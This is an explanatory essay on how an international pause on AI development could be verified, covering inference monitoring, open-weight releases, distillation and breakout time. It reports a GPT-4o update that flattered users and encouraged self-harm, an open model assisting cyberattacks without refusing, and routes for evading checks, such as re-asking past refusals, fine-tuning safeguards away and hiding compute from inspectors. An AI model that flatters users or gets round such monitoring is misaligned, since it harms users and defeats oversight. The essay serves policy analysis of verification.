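One of Barnett's two ways to monitor inference, looking for forbidden work, would let people keep using a dangerous model for harmless purposes. Part of the technology exists, because developers already use classifiers to check requests and answers on their own services. Under a pause, however, inspectors would also have to check operators who might want to break the rules, including governments. AI research would be especially hard to recognise, since much of it looks like ordinary programming.

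IFP describes meters that record a data centre's power use and other measurements to infer what kind of work the chips are doing without revealing sensitive information. These might distinguish training from inference, but it is hard to see how they could tell a model improving a training algorithm from one repairing a bank's software.

To make that distinction, an inspector has to examine what the model is doing. This would expose companies' trade secrets, patients' medical questions and military plans to someone who might work for a rival state. IFP suggests using a trusted AI system as the inspector. It would examine the records, report only whether the operator had broken the agreement, and then have its memory wiped. Both sides would have to be confident that the system was honest and that nobody could trick it.

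### Verifying approved models

If chips run only models from an approved list, inspectors don't need to know what people use them for. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025) describes a method that could help check this, though it is meant mainly to catch someone smuggling weights out through a model's answers. The operator logs every input and output, the model version, and the *seed*, a number that determines the model's random choices. A separate server then re-runs a random sample with a trusted copy of the model and checks whether the results match.

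Small differences in hardware and software can change a model's output even when the operator is honest, so the comparison has to allow for them. *DiFR* (2025) presents a statistical test that reliably detects wrong settings in batches of 5,000 to 10,000 tokens, without changes to standard inference software. Testing a batch that large can't show which answer is wrong. A more sensitive version examines the model's internal calculations and can detect subtle changes from a single token.

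A small sample can be enough to catch a large violation. Suppose the server re-runs one answer in 1,000 and always recognises when that answer came from a forbidden model. If an operator uses such a model for 1,000 answers, the server has a 63 per cent chance of catching at least one, and for 5,000 answers the chance is over 99 per cent.

This method works only if the log is complete. An operator could run a forbidden model on chips that the log lists as idle, so inspectors would also have to account for each chip's time, perhaps with power meters or security features in the chip. Privacy also remains a problem, because the method requires a record of every conversation. The server that re-runs the sample could stay in the operator's building to keep the records away from a rival state, but inspectors would then have to trust a machine that the operator could physically access.

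IFP says that none of these technologies is mature and that, by some optimistic counts, barely 50 people in the world work on technical verification. It recommends a pilot data centre built for verification, and competitions that award prizes to teams that cheat without the others noticing. IFP expects that states wanting a reliable agreement before such tools were ready would have to rely on measures such as large-scale inspections or shutting down data centres. Barnett likewise describes, as a last resort, switching off chips and letting a rival's inspectors confirm that they are off. A pause enforced this way would stop ordinary uses of AI along with the dangerous ones.

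### How many sites inspectors must cover

According to Barnett, relatively few large data centres hold most of the world's AI computing power, but monitoring inference would mean covering small clusters as well.

Suppose, using illustrative numbers, that the world has 20 million AI chips and 200 sites with at least 10,000 each. If nobody can train a dangerous model with fewer than 10,000 chips, inspectors have to cover those 200 sites. If a dangerous model already exists and runs on 32 chips, inspectors also have to cover every smaller cluster with at least 32 chips. The number of smaller clusters depends on how many chips are outside the large sites and the average size of those clusters.

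| Chips in smaller clusters | Average smaller cluster | Smaller sites | All sites | Increase over 200 sites |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% (1 million) | 500 chips | 2,000 | 2,200 | 11 times |
| 5% (1 million) | 100 chips | 10,000 | 10,200 | 51 times |
| 10% (2 million) | 500 chips | 4,000 | 4,200 | 21 times |
| 10% (2 million) | 100 chips | 20,000 | 20,200 | 101 times |

In the last row, the large sites still have 90 per cent of the chips but make up 1 per cent of the places to inspect. If one team can visit 50 sites a year, visiting every large site annually would take four teams, and visiting all 20,200 sites would take 404.

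Inspectors would also have to make fewer mistakes when monitoring use than when monitoring training. Suppose they miss 1 per cent of the 2 million chips in smaller clusters. A violator would find it hard to combine those 20,000 scattered chips for a large training run, although better methods of training across distant sites could make this easier. But the same chips would be enough for 625 groups to each run a dangerous model on 32 chips.

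A government worried mainly about automated AI research might inspect only sites with more than 1,000 chips, but those inspections would do little against a terrorist group that needed just one copy of a model.

Governments can make monitoring easier by limiting the number of small clusters before a pause. Barnett recommends restricting direct sales of AI chips to small buyers and encouraging them to rent computing power from large data centres instead. This would keep more new chips where inspectors could find them, but it would not recover chips that small buyers already own.

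## Open-weight releases and copied capabilities

Governments can inspect data centres for a dangerous model only while they know roughly who has a copy. Once the weights are public, anyone with suitable hardware may be running the model, and nobody can collect the copies. Some of a model's abilities can also spread without its weights, if another developer trains a model on its answers. How much a late pause achieves therefore depends on what people have already published or copied, and on whether the pause also covers developers who publish weights.

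### Release, leaks and distillation

The developer of an open-weight model puts the weights online for anyone to download, change and run. People often call such models open source, but most of their developers don't release the training data or code. The result is much the same when someone posts a closed model's leaked weights publicly, as happened with Meta's Llama in 2023.

In distillation, a developer sends many questions to a stronger model (the *teacher*), collects the answers, and trains its own model (the *student*) to give similar ones. The student picks up some of the teacher's abilities but has its own weights. Developers commonly use distillation to make smaller, cheaper versions of their own models.

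| Route | What others get | What the original developer can still do |
|---|---|---|
| Deliberate release | The whole model, which they can run and modify | Publish a safer version, warn users, stop hosting the model itself |
| Public leak | The whole model, which the developer may never have prepared for public use | Ask websites to remove the files, trace the leak, warn likely targets |
| Distillation | Some of the model's abilities, in a different model | Close the accounts involved, limit what the model reveals, withdraw it from service |

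*Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) compares two OpenAI models to show that a developer can't withdraw a model after publishing its weights. In April 2025, outside testers found that an update to GPT-4o made the model flatter users excessively and encourage self-harm, so OpenAI restored the previous version. It could not have done that with its open-weight model gpt-oss-120b, which people were downloading more than 3 million times a month. A licence can forbid harmful uses, but the developer may be unable to enforce it. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) cites allegations that Meta's open models were used for Chinese military purposes, which Meta's licence prohibited.

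A developer whose model's answers have been used without permission to train another model, called a student, is in a better position than one that has released its weights, because it still controls the original model. But the answers others have collected remain useful for training, and if they publish the student's weights, the copied capabilities are as hard to recall as those of any other open-weight model. A moratorium that stops only training and leaves a dangerous model on sale also lets people keep collecting its answers to train students. That training may use little enough computation to stay under the moratorium's limit, so the moratorium would need a separate rule against it.

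### How far behind open models are

The four-month lag that Epoch AI reported in May 2026 is an average for the best open models since January. It corresponds to 8 points on the group's capabilities index, about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. For example, Kimi K2.6, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI released in April 2026, scored 151.6, and Google's Gemini 3 Pro had scored 153.5 five months earlier. Epoch's uncertainty range for K2.6, 148 to 159, is wider than the average gap, so we can't say precisely how far behind any one model is.

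The lag also varies with the date and the test. According to Özcan and colleagues, Epoch AI put it at 5 to 22 months in 2024. A later Epoch AI estimate was three months, while Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* gives about seven months on a test of visual reasoning about furniture assembly. The *Singapore Consensus* (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, 2026), a list of research priorities with more than 100 contributors, gives 3 to 12 months, depending on the ability.

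For a pause, the lag in dangerous abilities matters more than the average lag. In *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, AISI concluded that two leading Chinese open models, Z.AI's GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek's V4-Pro, were four to seven months behind the closed frontier. Open models released between January and September 2025 were six to ten months behind.

The testers used 70 short tasks, such as finding a software flaw or working out what an unfamiliar program does, and longer simulated attacks. On the short tasks, GLM-5.2 matched closed models released four months before it, and V4-Pro matched one released five months before it. In a 32-step attack on a simulated corporate network, GLM-5.2 got as far as a model almost seven months older. V4-Pro did worse on that attack than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and had never been among the best models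 for cyber work. V4-Pro's lag there was therefore longer than AISI's headline range, although AISI gives the long attacks less weight because it has fewer of them.

AISI warns against applying these figures to other abilities, such as biology, because it tested only cyber skills. It also doesn't treat them as a forecast, because open developers might take longer to match the unusually large gains that two closed models, Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, made in April 2026. AISI and its US counterpart saw an early sign of this when they tested Moonshot's next model, Kimi K3, on 41 flaws in the Chrome browser. The Decoder reports that K3 did better than GLM-5.2 but was well behind the leading US models.

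Open models are also easy and cheap to misuse once they have an ability. V4-Pro occasionally refused a task, but the testers got around this by asking again. K3 helped with attacks without refusing. At advertised prices, one long attack attempt cost about $85 with the closed models and an estimated $1.19 with V4-Pro, so an attacker could make about 70 attempts with V4-Pro for the price of one with a closed model.

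### Three rules for open developers

Suppose a closed model crosses a danger threshold in month 0, a two-year pause begins in month 2, and open models are four months behind closed ones. When the pause begins, the best open models will match the closed models of month −2. Without a pause, an open model would cross the threshold in month 4.

The pause could bind open developers from the first day. It could also let them train until they match the best closed model, which might seem fair to companies and countries that are behind. Or it might not bind them at all, because their governments have not joined. The table gives the results for Epoch's average lag and for the top of AISI's cyber range. Everything else in the table is illustrative, including the assumption that open models normally improve as steadily as closed ones did.

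| Rule for open developers | First dangerous open model, 4-month lag | First dangerous open model, 7-month lag | Open models when the pause ends in month 26 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bound at once | Month 28 | Month 31 | 2 or 5 months of progress below the threshold |
| May catch up | Month 4 | Month 7 | Level with the paused closed models |
| Not bound, same pace | Month 4 | Month 7 | 20 or 17 months of progress ahead of them |
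| Not bound, half the pace | Month 6 | Month 12 | 8 or 5 months of progress ahead of them |

If the pause binds open developers from the start, the ability stays out of public hands throughout. But with a four-month lag, open models are only two months of ordinary progress short of it. Better agent software or fine-tuning might close that gap.

A rule that lets laggards catch up makes the dangerous ability public for 22 of the 24 months. A government could avoid this by letting them train such a model but not publish it. More holders would then have to guard dangerous weights, which is a serious problem but a smaller one than a public download.

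With no rule, open developers working at their old pace overtake the paused companies in month 6. The pause would then mainly give the lead to developers who publish their work, and criminals and terrorists, as well as rival states, could get their models.

Binding open developers to a pause works only if it begins before they have caught up. If they lag by four months, a government has four months to act after the first dangerous closed model is released. If the pause began in month 5, people would already have downloaded a dangerous open model. Epoch and AISI measure the lag between release dates, so a government would have two more months if a company finished a dangerous model two months before releasing it and told the government right away. But four months is an average, so a particular open model could arrive sooner.

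### What Kimi K3 owes to distillation

Open developers outside a pause might slow down if they have relied mostly on training their models on closed models' outputs, because their models would have less to learn from those outputs as they caught up. A developer with good researchers and enough chips could overtake the paused companies. It is hard to tell from outside which kind a developer is, as a dispute over Kimi K3 showed.

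Moonshot presented K3 in mid-July 2026. According to a Russian news report, The Insider's *Белый дом обвинил китайских создателей самой мощной открытой ИИ-модели Kimi K3*, it has 2.8 trillion weights, making it the largest open language model so far, and on several benchmarks only Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol did better. On July 22, the White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, wrote that the government had "information that Moonshot AI distilled Anthropic's Fable". NDTV's *US Alleges China's Moonshot Used Anthropic To Build Powerful AI* quotes his further claim that Moonshot had built an internal platform that switched between several access methods to avoid detection.

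There is some independent evidence that K3 learned from Claude. Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist at the AI safety group Redwood Research, found that K3 introduced itself as Claude in a significant share of its answers. Anthropic had already accused Moonshot in February of collecting more than 3.4 million exchanges with Claude through fake accounts. By September, it had counted nearly 200 million suspicious exchanges, which it attributed to Chinese developers including Alibaba, Moonshot and Z.AI. But Anthropic competes with these companies and can't see what they did with Claude's answers. A model could also learn to call itself Claude from text people posted online, so Greenblatt's result doesn't show that Moonshot collected Claude's answers itself, or how much they helped K3.

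*AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3* (Shen, 2026) reports that critics of the accusation pointed to this lack of evidence. Some also argued that nobody owns the copyright in a model's answers, so using them isn't theft. A Moonshot employee, Randy Xian, noted that Fable 5 went public on July 1 and K3 came out on July 15, and joked that his company must have trained a frontier model in 15 days.

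Xian's dates rule out less than he implied. Fable 5 had also been on sale for three days in June, before its suspension, and older Claude models had been available for much longer. A developer can add distillation near the end of training, when a couple of weeks may be enough. Still, the short window makes it unlikely that most of K3's capabilities came from Fable. Moonshot says K3's gains came from original changes to the model's architecture. As Transformer's *DeepSeek’s boss made the case for export controls* concluded that month, nobody outside the company knows how much of K3's ability came from distillation rather than its developers' own work.

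Later reporting suggests that distillation helps Chinese developers, but that they can switch to other models when the ones they prefer to distill are better protected. In November, people familiar with the companies said that better safeguards at Anthropic and OpenAI had slowed Moonshot and helped delay Z.AI's next flagship, according to The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development*. Moonshot had responded by distilling models from Google and Meta. If these anonymous sources are right, one or two companies can't end distillation by themselves, and during a pause every company with a strong model on sale would have to block it.

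Access to chips may matter at least as much. One of the same sources said Moonshot expected the time between its major releases to double, from six months to a year or more, if it lost access to computing power abroad. That is roughly the half-pace case in the table, in which open developers still pass the threshold during the pause.

Distillation may also copy some abilities better than others. The Decoder suggests that this might explain why K3 was comparatively weak at exploiting software flaws. Fable 5 blocks many cyber requests, so anyone collecting its answers would get plenty of ordinary code but few working attacks. If this is the reason, a teacher model's safeguards protect against copying as well as misuse. Showing this would require testing more than one student model, and a student that programs very well could still learn to exploit flaws from other sources.

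### Making open weights resist modification

A developer could publish a model more safely if it lacked dangerous abilities and they were hard to restore. Filters and refusal training don't achieve this, and people have already published thousands of open models fine-tuned to remove their safeguards. Casper and colleagues write that fine-tuning on enough data can undo any safeguard, so researchers can only hope to make harmful changes more difficult.

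The most durable method so far is to filter the training data. Before training, the developer removes documents about subjects such as the laboratory methods behind biological weapons, so the model never learns them. An attacker then has to teach the model the subject instead of just removing its refusals. Researchers test this by fine-tuning the filtered model on harmful material and measuring how much of the ability it gains. Casper and colleagues report that filtering can greatly reduce what a model knows about dangerous biology, and that filtered models resist attempts to teach them harmful behaviour from a few examples. One filtering method needed less than 1 per cent of the computation used for training, but it also removed many harmless documents.

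Filtering training data works best when the developer can leave out a whole field of science or engineering. It does little to prevent toxic language or to keep a model refusing harmful requests, and it has also failed on narrow scientific topics. One attempt with gpt-oss was ineffective. Nobody yet knows how well filtering can work in cybersecurity, where attackers and defenders need much of the same knowledge. Models can also work out some facts from harmless documents that hint at them, and a user can give a filtered model the missing papers.

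Developers have to filter data before training, so filtering can't fix the dangerous models that already exist when a late pause begins. A limit on training might also stop developers from training a replacement on filtered data. The alternative is *unlearning*, further training meant to remove knowledge from a finished model. Researchers have found it hard to remove what a model has already learned, and Bengio and colleagues still list reliable unlearning as an unsolved problem. An early pause would give developers time to work on both methods before they had a dangerous model.

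Before releasing a model, a developer can also test how dangerous a modified copy could become by retraining it for harm. OpenAI ran this kind of test on gpt-oss-120b before publishing it in August 2025. Zhang (2026), in *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, reports that the model scored only 1.2 percentage points below one of OpenAI's leading closed models on practical biology questions, and that the best models came within five points of OpenAI's estimate for human experts. OpenAI concluded that the release could add new biological capabilities, but published the weights anyway.

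Such a test gives a minimum estimate of what attackers could do, since real attackers may have better data or more patience than the testers. They can also use methods invented after the release, possibly years later if a pause kept the model near the frontier. Only one attacker has to succeed, because a person who has removed a model's safeguards can publish the result for everyone else, as Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) point out in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*.

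The size of the largest open models offers some protection. Even at one byte per weight, K3 takes up 2.8 terabytes, so running it requires expensive hardware, and fine-tuning it requires more. Tse and colleagues think this concentrates the risk from such models among well-resourced attackers. They also argue that developers should set lower danger thresholds for open releases than for closed ones, because fewer safeguards remain after an open release. Z.AI, which makes GLM-5.2, helped write these recommendations, so at least one leading open developer accepts the principle.

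### The case for open weights

Open weights let people outside the leading companies check those companies' claims and do safety research that needs direct access to a model. AISI's researchers use open models for this research, and the release of DeepSeek's R1 let independent groups study a model close to the frontier. Ending open releases during a pause would leave more of this work to the staff of a few companies.

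Open models also have advantages for defenders. A hospital can run one on its own computers without sending patient records to anyone, and a security team can adapt one to its own software. Neither can lose access because someone withdraws the model, as users of Fable 5 and Mythos 5 did in June 2026. Jensen Huang, the head of Nvidia, argues that a world relying on a single model would be much more vulnerable because it would have a single point of failure. His argument holds even though Nvidia sells the chips that people use to run open models.

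Zhang doubts that open release helps defenders as much as its supporters hope. Defenders have to cover every way in because an attacker needs only one, and they may not trust an unreliable AI tool in an important system. An early survey of experts suggested that attackers would have the advantage, at least in the short term.

The political argument over open weights is about power, because they let smaller companies, universities and poorer countries build on advanced AI without permission from a US or Chinese company, and adapt it to languages that commercial developers neglect. David Sacks, who has advised the White House on AI, accuses the leading closed developers of wanting the government to eliminate their open competitors. Dean Ball, a policy analyst with ties to OpenAI, thinks frontier models are approaching the point where publishing them is too dangerous, though he says he doesn't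 like that conclusion. A long pause would intensify the disagreement, because the companies with the best closed models when it began would keep their lead for years.

Much of the argument depends on *marginal risk*, meaning how much a release adds to what people could already do. If three similar open models are available, a fourth may add almost nothing. For example, in OpenAI's results, open models from DeepSeek and Moonshot already scored about as well as gpt-oss on the biology questions. But as Zhang notes, people need to agree on a baseline before they can measure marginal risk, and they often can't agree on one.

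The baseline also moves with every release. Suppose ten releases in a row each make a certain kind of attack 5 per cent more likely than before. Each developer can truthfully say that its own model added little, but the ten releases together have made the attack 63 per cent more likely.

A pause that binds everyone would stop the baseline from rising, so a stolen model would keep its lead for longer. For the same reason, the first open model above the threshold would do far more harm than it would during a race, and a ban on publishing such models would therefore achieve far more. A government could continue to allow the weaker open models that are already public, so most of the research and local uses that depend on them could continue.

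## Developers outside the pause and breakout time

Developers of open models might continue during a pause, and so might others. A *non-participant* is any state, company or group that keeps developing AI while others stop. The danger it poses depends mainly on how many chips it has and whether it has to hide them.

A rival that openly stays outside the pause has not agreed to any limits, so it can train on every chip it owns, buy more, hire freely and sell the results. Inspections are no use against it because everybody already knows what it is doing. Other countries can only persuade it, cut off its supplies or threaten it.

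A signatory that cheats has promised to stop but secretly continues a project. It may have a government's money and spies, but it can use only the chips it has hidden, and every extra engineer or megawatt makes the project easier to find.

A small group with untracked chips, such as a criminal gang or a few determined researchers, probably couldn't train a frontier model, but it could run or fine-tune one that somebody else had made. Such groups therefore matter most in a late pause, when dangerous models already exist.

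### When one country pauses

A country that pauses alone gradually loses its lead. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the US stopped, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. At that rate, US companies would be about two months ahead after a four-month pause and about six months behind after a one-year pause.

The lead might last longer than this. Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote Plan A, argues in 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027’s author returns with a plan to change the ending* (2026) that Chinese progress largely follows US progress, so slowing the US would slow China too. If Chinese companies progressed at half their usual speed, a six-month lead would last a year.

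How long it takes a rival to build a dangerous model depends on where the leader stopped. Suppose the leader is six months ahead and the rival continues at its normal pace. If the leader's best model is already dangerous, the rival will have a dangerous model in six months. If the leader stopped a year before it would have built one, the rival will need 18 months. In both cases, the rival eventually builds a dangerous model unless it also stops.

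Plan A considers a version of this, in which the leading US company uses part of its lead for safety work, and describes it as better than racing but still bad. *What Is AI 2040?* (Hamamoto, 2026), a consultant's guide to the plan, reports the plan's view that a few months would not be enough for safety teams that were too small and too rushed.

Adding China to the pause would allow more time, but Scher and colleagues expect the next closest developer would then catch up, probably within a couple of years. They think the US and China together could bring in nearly every other country by offering security and access to AI, and by sanctioning those that refused.

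However, China might not accept the terms. *Introduction for and reactions to Plan A*, a survey of responses to the plan, includes one critic who thinks China could accept equality with the US in AI but not an agreement that made US superiority permanent. Another critic expects the US to insist on staying ahead. If both are right, the two countries could not reach a deal, and China would remain an open rival.

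### When the main developers all pause

Under an international pause, each government needs evidence that the others use their declared data centres only for permitted work and have no undeclared ones. The second is harder to establish because inspectors have to look for sites that may not exist, and failing to find any is weak evidence that there are none.

*Verification for International AI Governance* (2025), a report from Oxford University's AI Governance Initiative, finds that governments could verify rules for AI in declared data centres within a few years if they made a serious effort, even on pessimistic technical and political assumptions. Part of that effort would be installing purpose-built hardware. If a late pause starts before the work is finished, signatories will have to rely on cruder checks when a violator's breakout time is shortest.

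No inspection system can guarantee that it will catch a violator immediately, but inspectors need to be able to catch violators before they finish.

### Breakout time, from Iran to AI

In nuclear arms control, breakout time is how long a country would need to produce enough weapons-grade uranium for one bomb if it stopped following the rules. The 2015 agreement with Iran aimed to keep that time at a year or more by limiting Iran's centrifuges, its stock of enriched uranium and the level of enrichment. Iran could still have built a bomb, but inspectors would have had time to notice and other governments time to respond.

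For AI, *breakout time* is how long a violator would need to get from the permitted level of capability to a dangerous one. An essay posted on the forum LessWrong in September 2026, just before a summit between Presidents Trump and Xi, proposes setting the limits of a pause by this measure. Under the proposal, the permitted level would be low enough that even a skilled and well-funded violator would still need years to reach a dangerous one, whereas a government would normally look for the highest level that is safe in itself. The essay defines a dangerous model as one that can improve itself without human help or help people attack others with biological weapons.

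The two approaches give different answers because AI models help to build their successors. A model 80 per cent of the way to the dangerous level may be harmless, but it is a better research assistant than one at 60 per cent. A violator who starts from the stronger model has less progress to make and makes it faster. A later pause permits stronger models, so it leaves inspectors less time to catch a violator.

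Uranium enrichment is more like this than the author suggests. The author points out that having half the uranium for a bomb doesn't help a country enrich the other half, but most of the work of enrichment goes into raising natural uranium to a purity of a few per cent, and the remaining steps are much quicker. The Iran agreement limited the level of enrichment as well as the amount of uranium for this reason.

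AI should be easier to control in one respect, because only one company, ASML in the Netherlands, makes the machines needed to print the most advanced chips, while several countries can supply parts for centrifuges. According to the essay, ASML makes about 60 of these machines a year, at $200 million to $400 million each. But a large stock of AI chips already exists and nobody monitors it well, whereas Iran had no bomb when it signed.

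The essay recommends a breakout time of at least two to three years, because governments may need a year to react and estimates of AI progress are unreliable. If breakout time is estimated at three years but is really one, there is still time to act, whereas there probably isn't if it is estimated at one year but is really four months. The recommendation is one person's judgement, and the author admits to having written the piece quickly.

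The author also guesses that, at the pace of September 2026, companies were only one to two years from a model that could improve itself without help. A covert project would have fewer chips and take longer, but the target would still be hard to meet with the models that already existed. A government could lengthen the breakout time by lowering the limit on how many chips anyone may hold or, more drastically, by destroying the strongest models' weights. The author suggests that a pause permitting a weaker model might allow twice as many chips for the same breakout time. The limits would tighten if somebody leaked a better training method.

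The design does nothing to keep an agreement in force. The blogger Scott Alexander, who contributed some of Plan A's text, notes in *Introducing Plan A* that the Iran deal barely lasted two years. He fairly blames politics rather than the way the limits worked, but an AI agreement would face politics too.

### Calculating breakout time

We can estimate breakout time with a simple model that uses *effective compute*, which is the amount of computation a project uses, adjusted for how efficiently its methods turn computation into ability. A project doubles its effective compute if it doubles its chips or finds a method that needs half as much computation for the same result.

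Let *G* be the remaining gap, meaning the factor by which a covert project has to increase its effective compute to build a dangerous model. Let *g* be the factor it gains each year. After *t* years its effective compute has grown by *g*<sup>*t*</sup>, and it reaches the dangerous level when this equals *G*. Solving for *t* gives

*t* = ln *G* / ln *g*

where ln is the natural logarithm. For illustration, say that the project's methods become three times as efficient each year and that it also doubles its chips, so *g* is 6. A 100-fold gap then takes 2.6 years and a 10-fold gap takes 1.3.

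| Yearly gain (*g*) | 10-fold gap | 100-fold gap | 1,000-fold gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 times | 2.1 years | 4.2 years | 6.3 years |
| 6 times | 1.3 years | 2.6 years | 3.9 years |
| 16 times | 10 months | 1.7 years | 2.5 years |
| 60 times | 7 months | 1.1 years | 1.7 years |

The threefold rate is an estimate of past progress in algorithms that Scher and colleagues use. The other rates and the gaps are illustrative.

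For a breakout time of two to three years, a government would need a gap of 9-fold to 27-fold if violators gain threefold a year, or 36-fold to 216-fold if they gain sixfold. If they gain 60-fold, the gap would have to be at least 3,600-fold, which would probably mean permitting only models far weaker than those people already use. A 30-fold gap may give the government three years at the threefold rate or ten months at the 60-fold rate, and it can't observe the actual rate.

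The formula assumes that *g* stays constant, but according to the LessWrong essay, it rises as models improve. For example, a violator with a 100-fold gap to close might have models that don't help with the first tenfold gain but then double the speed of its research on algorithms. Its yearly gain from algorithms would rise from threefold to ninefold while its yearly gain from chips stayed at twofold, so *g* would rise from 6 to 18. The first tenfold gain would take 15 months and the second would take 10. A pause that started after the first tenfold gain would therefore leave 10 of the 25 months, which is less than half.

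A stolen model can help a violator both by narrowing the gap and by speeding up research. The table assumes that inspectors have a steady 50 per cent chance per year of finding a covert project. All the numbers in the table are illustrative.

| What the violator steals | Gap | Yearly gain | Breakout time | Chance that inspectors find it first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 100-fold | 6 times | 2.6 years | 83% |
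| A model that is 10 times closer | 10-fold | 6 times | 1.3 years | 59% |
| The same model, which also doubles research speed | 10-fold | 18 times | 10 months | 42% |
| A model that is already dangerous | None | Irrelevant | None | 0% |

The last row describes a late pause. If the developers already have a dangerous model, a thief needs no further research or large training runs, so monitoring those activities can't provide any warning. Inspectors would have to detect the theft itself or the use of the model afterwards.

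### How fast algorithms improve

Breakout time is so sensitive to *g* that the speed of algorithmic progress is one of the main points of disagreement about how long a pause could last. According to research that Scher and colleagues cite, the computation needed to reach a fixed level of ability has fallen about threefold a year, or halved roughly every eight months.

But progress is uneven. According to the same research, the transformer alone cut the computation needed by a factor of 7.2, equal to roughly two years of ordinary progress. If a covert project made a discovery of that size, a 100-fold gap would shrink to 14-fold without anyone outside the project knowing. With *g* at 6, its breakout time would fall from 2.6 years to 1.5.

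The average may also be a poor guide to a project that is behind. It measures how quickly researchers discovered new methods, but a project that is behind can copy published methods or train on a better model's answers. That could be much faster, which is why the table goes up to 60. A covert project might instead be slower than average, because it would have few chips for experiments and some past improvements mainly helped developers with a lot of computing power.

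Better algorithms also make inspections harder, because a violator needs fewer chips. If training a dangerous model takes 10,000 chips when a pause begins, and better algorithms cut that number by two-thirds each year, it would take about 1,100 chips after two years and 41 after five. Scher and colleagues warn that consumer computers would eventually be enough to train such a model. They doubt that anyone could monitor consumer computers, and think it would be wrong to try.

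Alexander similarly argues that once people can train a dangerous model on the hardware of an ordinary university department, two governments that don't trust each other can no longer make a deal, because anyone could be hiding a few scattered supercomputers. A pause therefore has to slow research as well, or end before training takes so little hardware.

### The MIRI researchers' draft agreement

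Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) propose slowing AI research. Under their draft agreement, a coalition led by the US and China would limit some of that research along with training and chips, because progress in any one of the three could make up for limits on the others.

The coalition would forbid training runs of more than 10<sup>24</sup> computing operations. Runs between 10<sup>22</sup> and 10<sup>24</sup> would need its approval and monitoring, and smaller runs would need no permission. DeepSeek-R1 and gpt-oss-120b, two open models released in 2025, used four to five times the upper limit. The draft sets the limit this low because nobody knows how much computation would produce a dangerous model, and because better algorithms will make models trained at the limit steadily stronger.

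Outside monitored sites, nobody would be allowed to keep more than 16 Nvidia H100 chips, or the equivalent, in one place. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. If each chip does, for illustration, 400 trillion useful operations a second, a group with 16 would take 18 days to reach the lower threshold and about five years to reach the upper one. The chip limit would therefore keep small groups from training large models, at least until algorithms improved a great deal, but it would do much less to stop them from running existing models.

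To enforce the limit, governments would have to find the chips already in use. The draft relies on sales records, power consumption, intelligence, inspections and whistleblowers. It rejects a register based on voluntary declarations alone, because the US and China would each assume the other was hiding chips. Tracking only new chips would not be enough either, even if they soon outnumbered the old ones, because the danger depends on how many unmonitored chips a project has, not on their share of the total.

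The research limits would cover work towards more capable general models and anything that undermined verification. Scher and colleagues think that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to do this research, so governments could check on them through interviews and ordinary intelligence work. Inspectors would also look for unfamiliar methods in the medium-sized training runs that the agreement allows, because finding one would show that someone had been doing forbidden research.

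The agreement proposed by Scher and colleagues would leave the chips in place, so a country that decided to break it openly could start training on them at once. If governments instead dismantled the chips and the factories that make them, rebuilding might take a country a decade or more. Scher and colleagues concede that their version has a shorter breakout time, but they accept this because people could keep using existing AI. They hope that good verification and a willingness to enforce the rules will be enough. Enforcement would start with diplomacy and sanctions, and could go as far as disrupting a violator's project.

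Their November 2025 draft is designed for an early pause. They argued against waiting because, once a dangerous model exists, governments have to control inference as well as training. They also suspect that few large secret data centres exist yet, but that governments will build them once they appreciate what AI can do.

### How much computing power could a state hide?

*AI 2040: Plan A*, the AI Futures Project's proposal, puts more weight on finding chips. Kokotajlo told 80,000 Hours that about 99 per cent of the computing power relevant to AI is in large data centres that their owners could declare. Alexander says the US and China could track down 98.5 per cent of existing chips.

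Hamamoto's fictional account of 2029 describes how the plan would track down AI chips. Companies that have bought more than 10,000 H100-equivalents, worth about $100 million, declare them first. Within a year, governments account for every company with more than 0.001 per cent of the world's computing power, or about 2,800 H100-equivalents. They can't trace about 1 per cent of sales, mostly because smugglers kept no records of their customers. Satellite images reveal half of the missing chips, and owners of the rest can hand them in for cash and an amnesty. By the end of the year, each side is confident that the other is hiding no more than about 1 per cent.

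The team has also estimated how much computing power a Chinese effort could secretly keep if it started diverting chips a year before the deal. In a passage from the plan's supplement, quoted in the discussion of *Additional research for Plan A*, the team says it is 80 per cent confident that the effort could get between 0.1 and 1.4 per cent of the world's AI computing power without giving the US clear evidence of a violation. The median estimate is equivalent to 1.5 million H100s, before allowing for the chance that inspectors find some later.

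Although 1.5 million H100s are a small share of the total, they could reach the MIRI draft's upper threshold in under half an hour, at the same illustrative speed of 400 trillion operations a second per chip. They could train a model with a thousand times as much computation in less than three weeks. A limit on training would not physically prevent a project of this size, so stopping it would depend on inspectors finding it.

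The Plan A team still thinks a covert project would probably fail. One member, commenting on the survey of reactions, wrote that such a project would have about a thirtieth of the computing power that the leading companies had before the deal. It would also struggle to use legally available models for AI research unnoticed, because inspectors would monitor inference. The team estimates a roughly 10 per cent chance that a covert project would reach the level of top human experts undetected by 2040. Alexander reports that the team calculated a hidden project would need more than a decade to get a decisive advantage.

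The ten-year figure is much longer than the simple formula suggests. If a project has a thirtieth of the computing power that the leading companies used to have, and its algorithms improve threefold a year, it makes up the difference in 3.1 years. The team must therefore be assuming that a covert project has to get well past the companies' old level, or that its algorithms improve much more slowly than the whole field's did. Both assumptions are plausible, but the ten-year figure depends on at least one of them. A project with few chips can run few experiments and can't ask outsiders for help, which would slow its work on algorithms.

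The estimate also assumes the deal starts in time. In the discussion of the team's research plans, the same group says that covert projects become much more worrying if the slowdown starts once models can already automate programming. It thinks the prospects are very good if the deal starts a year before that point, and better still if earlier. The LessWrong essay makes the same argument, which this group has tried to model in detail.

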